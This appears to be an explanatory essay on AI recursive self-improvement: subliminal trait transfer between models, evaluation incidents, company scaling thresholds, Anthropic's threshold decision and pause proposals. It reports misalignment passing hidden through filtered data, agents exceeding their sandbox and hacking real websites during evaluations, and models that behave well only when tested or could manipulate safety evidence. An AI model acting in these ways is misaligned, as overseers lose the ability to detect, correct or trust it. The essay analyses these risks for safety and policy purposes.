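1. They instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls. This was the teacher.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers, and threw out every answer that contained anything else.
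3. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. They asked the student in many different ways for its favourite animal.

After training, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

Cloud and colleagues then tested a more worrying trait by training the larger GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They again collected lists of numbers from it, this time removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the lists gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model and less than 1% for students in the control groups. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning about mathematics problems.

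The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose two networks start with identical internal numbers, and training slightly changes the first network's numbers. If the second network then takes a small training step towards imitating the first's outputs, its numbers move towards those of the first, or at least not away from them. This holds whatever the outputs are about, so a filter that looks for suspicious content may find nothing to remove.

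A laboratory that pretrains a new model from scratch starts with different numbers, which should break this hidden link. But it can build several generations faster by post-training the same base model, so the link could survive in some of the quickest versions of the loop. The effect would probably be weaker there than in the experiments, because Cloud and colleagues chose strong traits and trained each student only on the teacher's output, while a laboratory would mix such output with a lot of other data.

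A model can also pass on good traits in the same way. Anthropic hopes that sufficiently aligned models might discover better methods of alignment, or be wise enough to halt development if they found none. It also fears that the rare misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and less understood with each generation. If one in every 1,000 of a model's actions were seriously misaligned and that rate rose by half each generation, it would reach about 58 in 1,000 after ten generations. It would fall to about one in a million if it halved each generation instead.

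The outcome depends on whether developers and their models remove faults faster than self-improvement adds them. Developers have to rely on tests because nobody can prove that a successor is safe, partly for reasons that already troubled designers of provably self-improving machines. Anthropic concedes that people might not manage to build the tools needed to tell whether faults are increasing or decreasing.

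### Less time to learn from failures

People often discover a technology's flaws when it causes limited harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident led Anthropic to review its own evaluations. According to Mowshowitz, the company found that Claude had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents.

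Learning also takes time. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a gap in a classifier, an automatic filter, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company then raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). If progress were twice as fast, an eleven-month gap would span nearly two years of progress at the old rate, and if it were ten times as fast, more than nine years.

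Developers could release models more often, so that each jump is smaller. This would make it easier to tell which change caused a problem, but it wouldn't give anyone more time to notice the problem. AI can help people spot problems by looking for faults. Anthropic found that having Claude review every change to the company's code would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But these were ordinary software bugs, and a model that had learned to behave well during tests would be harder to catch.

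### A growing lead

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rival when AI doubles the developer's pace of progress, and the rival gets the same speedup six months later. The rival is still six months behind, but the leader now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year, so the gap in capability has doubled. The gap will continue to grow if the leader's pace keeps rising.

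The best reply is Hanson's 2008 argument that competitors copy each other, so a leader rarely keeps its discoveries to itself. But copying is harder when a company doesn't release its best model. Anthropic's August report describes a "Model 2" that the company kept for internal use. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Rivals can't study the answers of an unreleased model, and the public may not know what it can do.

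Many AI researchers expect more of this secrecy. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The most common reason was that releasing such a system would help competitors. Others thought scarce compute would be worth more in a company's own research than in serving customers. But ten interviewees pointed out that companies need revenue and investment, which push them to release their models.

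Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They most often worried about the concentration of power and about progress accelerating out of public view. Researchers at leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. They disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines" that trigger a strong response, but almost all the interviewees favoured measures to make companies more transparent.

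We can't infer what AI researchers in general think from the figure of 20 out of 25, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and chose many of them for having written or thought deeply about self-improvement. The reasons the interviewees gave are more useful than the percentages. The interviews also took place before there was good evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds.

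### Where companies draw the line

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have published policies that name dangerous capabilities and the precautions each capability calls for. Anthropic has its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI has its *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind has its *Frontier Safety Framework*; the table uses the 2025 versions of both.

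| Company | Threshold for AI that does AI research | What the company plans or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress is twice as fast, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, tests of alignment, and risk reports with outside review |
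| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet its "High" standard |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent exists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
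| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Strong protection against theft of the model, and a review of the case for its safety |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Stronger protection against theft, and a similar review |

These limits mostly correspond to the acceleration and autonomy thresholds. No company has set one at the self-sustaining threshold, perhaps because nobody can measure it. Anthropic comes closest, since it counts a doubling only if the trend also seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

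Anthropic defines the doubling as AI progress covering in one year what would otherwise take two. If compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled pace would mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has observed over at least three model generations without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, and not just more staff or compute, caused a substantial part of the doubling.

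The companies differ most in what happens after a model crosses the threshold. Of the limits in the table, only OpenAI's "Critical" threshold calls for a halt. But OpenAI says in the same framework that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic used to have a similar rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally.

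The recommendations are much stricter. A developer past the threshold should be able to argue convincingly that its models, whether used or stolen, won't make even teams backed by a leading state much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It should be able to argue the same about its own employees, including its chief executive. It should also show that nobody has trained dangerous goals into the models, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic warns that by then AI systems might be doing much of the research behind such arguments and might be able to manipulate the evidence.

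Anthropic says it made the change because if careful developers stop and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a reasonable argument against an unconditional promise to stop. But each company can use it to justify continuing because the others do, and the industry may then move faster than any of them thinks is safe.

### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

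Earlier in the year, METR had reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. Anthropic's July policy covers that possibility with its test for doubled progress.

The August report applied this test to models as of 15 July. Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic was less confident in that rating than before, because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

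After reading the private version, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed it by November, based on METR's later finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled by October.

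Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time and had to describe its risks to investors. In the first version of its prospectus, on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold.

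Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

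Acting on expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research behind them is finished. But it also makes the decision hard to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. It also had METR leave out some of the evidence, including the company's forecasts.

The decision has had few visible consequences. Anthropic told investors that it was evaluating the implications and would report further. When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, the July version was still in force. Under one rule in that policy that seems to apply, an outside expert must review a risk report if it covers a model that crosses the threshold and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. But the rule refers to individual models, and Anthropic has not said that any existing model crosses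 the threshold, so it is unclear whether the decision of 10 November requires such a review yet.

Mowshowitz expected something like this, and thinks a company will change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Mowshowitz also thinks the company will probably act if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't crossed a threshold. Thresholds would then add little to the company's own judgement. Mowshowitz would prefer companies to honour them even when they seem wrong, because a commitment is meant to settle the response before anyone has a reason to argue for an exception.

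### Proposals to slow down or stop

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It acknowledged that this would be difficult, because several well-funded laboratories in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

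Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a laboratory that secretly kept working during a pause could take the lead. Countries have developed ways to verify arms treaties, but it took decades. RSI probably makes verification harder, because much of the loop consists of experiments and post-training, which can each use less compute than a large pretraining run and so may be harder to detect. A single laboratory could pause without verification, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who leads.

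Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, thought competing companies were unlikely to agree to pause, with several of them about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had filed paperwork for its own share sale a week earlier, so some observers suspected that the warning was meant to create excitement. Critics have also accused the company of using safety to win rules that would slow its rivals, which it denies. These suspicions are a reason to examine Anthropic's motives, but they aren't evidence about whether a verified pause would make the world safer. The doubt about rivals is more serious, because the offer has no effect unless they accept it.

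In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that democratic governments and industry together control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first proposal on its own.

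In November, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling it infeasible and undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He wants a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, control the pace at the frontier, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

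According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the wait may get longer. If a generation of models takes six months, the extra two weeks slow the loop by only about 7%. If AI ever cut a generation to two weeks, the wait would halve the pace, and if it cut one to a day, each generation would take fifteen times as long.

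The rule therefore does little now but would matter much more if the loop became very fast. By Ord's argument, any fixed minimum on the generation time also rules out growth to infinity by a certain date. The two-week wait gives staff a chance to test a model before it can influence its successor, but it leaves little time to look for hidden faults. METR needed eleven weeks just to assess how fast Anthropic was progressing.

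Any slowdown that leaves out some developers gives them a chance to catch up. If American laboratories were a year of progress ahead and slowed to half their rivals' pace, the rivals would need two years to draw level. If limits on chip exports slowed the rivals, catching up would take longer. This objection to slowing down is therefore much weaker when the slowdown is short and the developer's lead is large.

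Laws or industry rules could also target RSI itself. Ord's paper mentions limits on how much capability may rise in a month, compulsory pauses at certain levels, and bans on some approaches. Field and colleagues cite scientists who met in Beijing and stated that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A manager who approved every training run would satisfy this rule even if AI did all the research and the manager understood none of it. A useful rule would therefore have to specify what people must understand before they approve a new model.

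Existing laws rely heavily on the companies' own policies. GovAI notes that such policies were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose most of the thresholds.

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation has largely stalled and that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill on AI. They may be able to pass one, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of the vote in each house.
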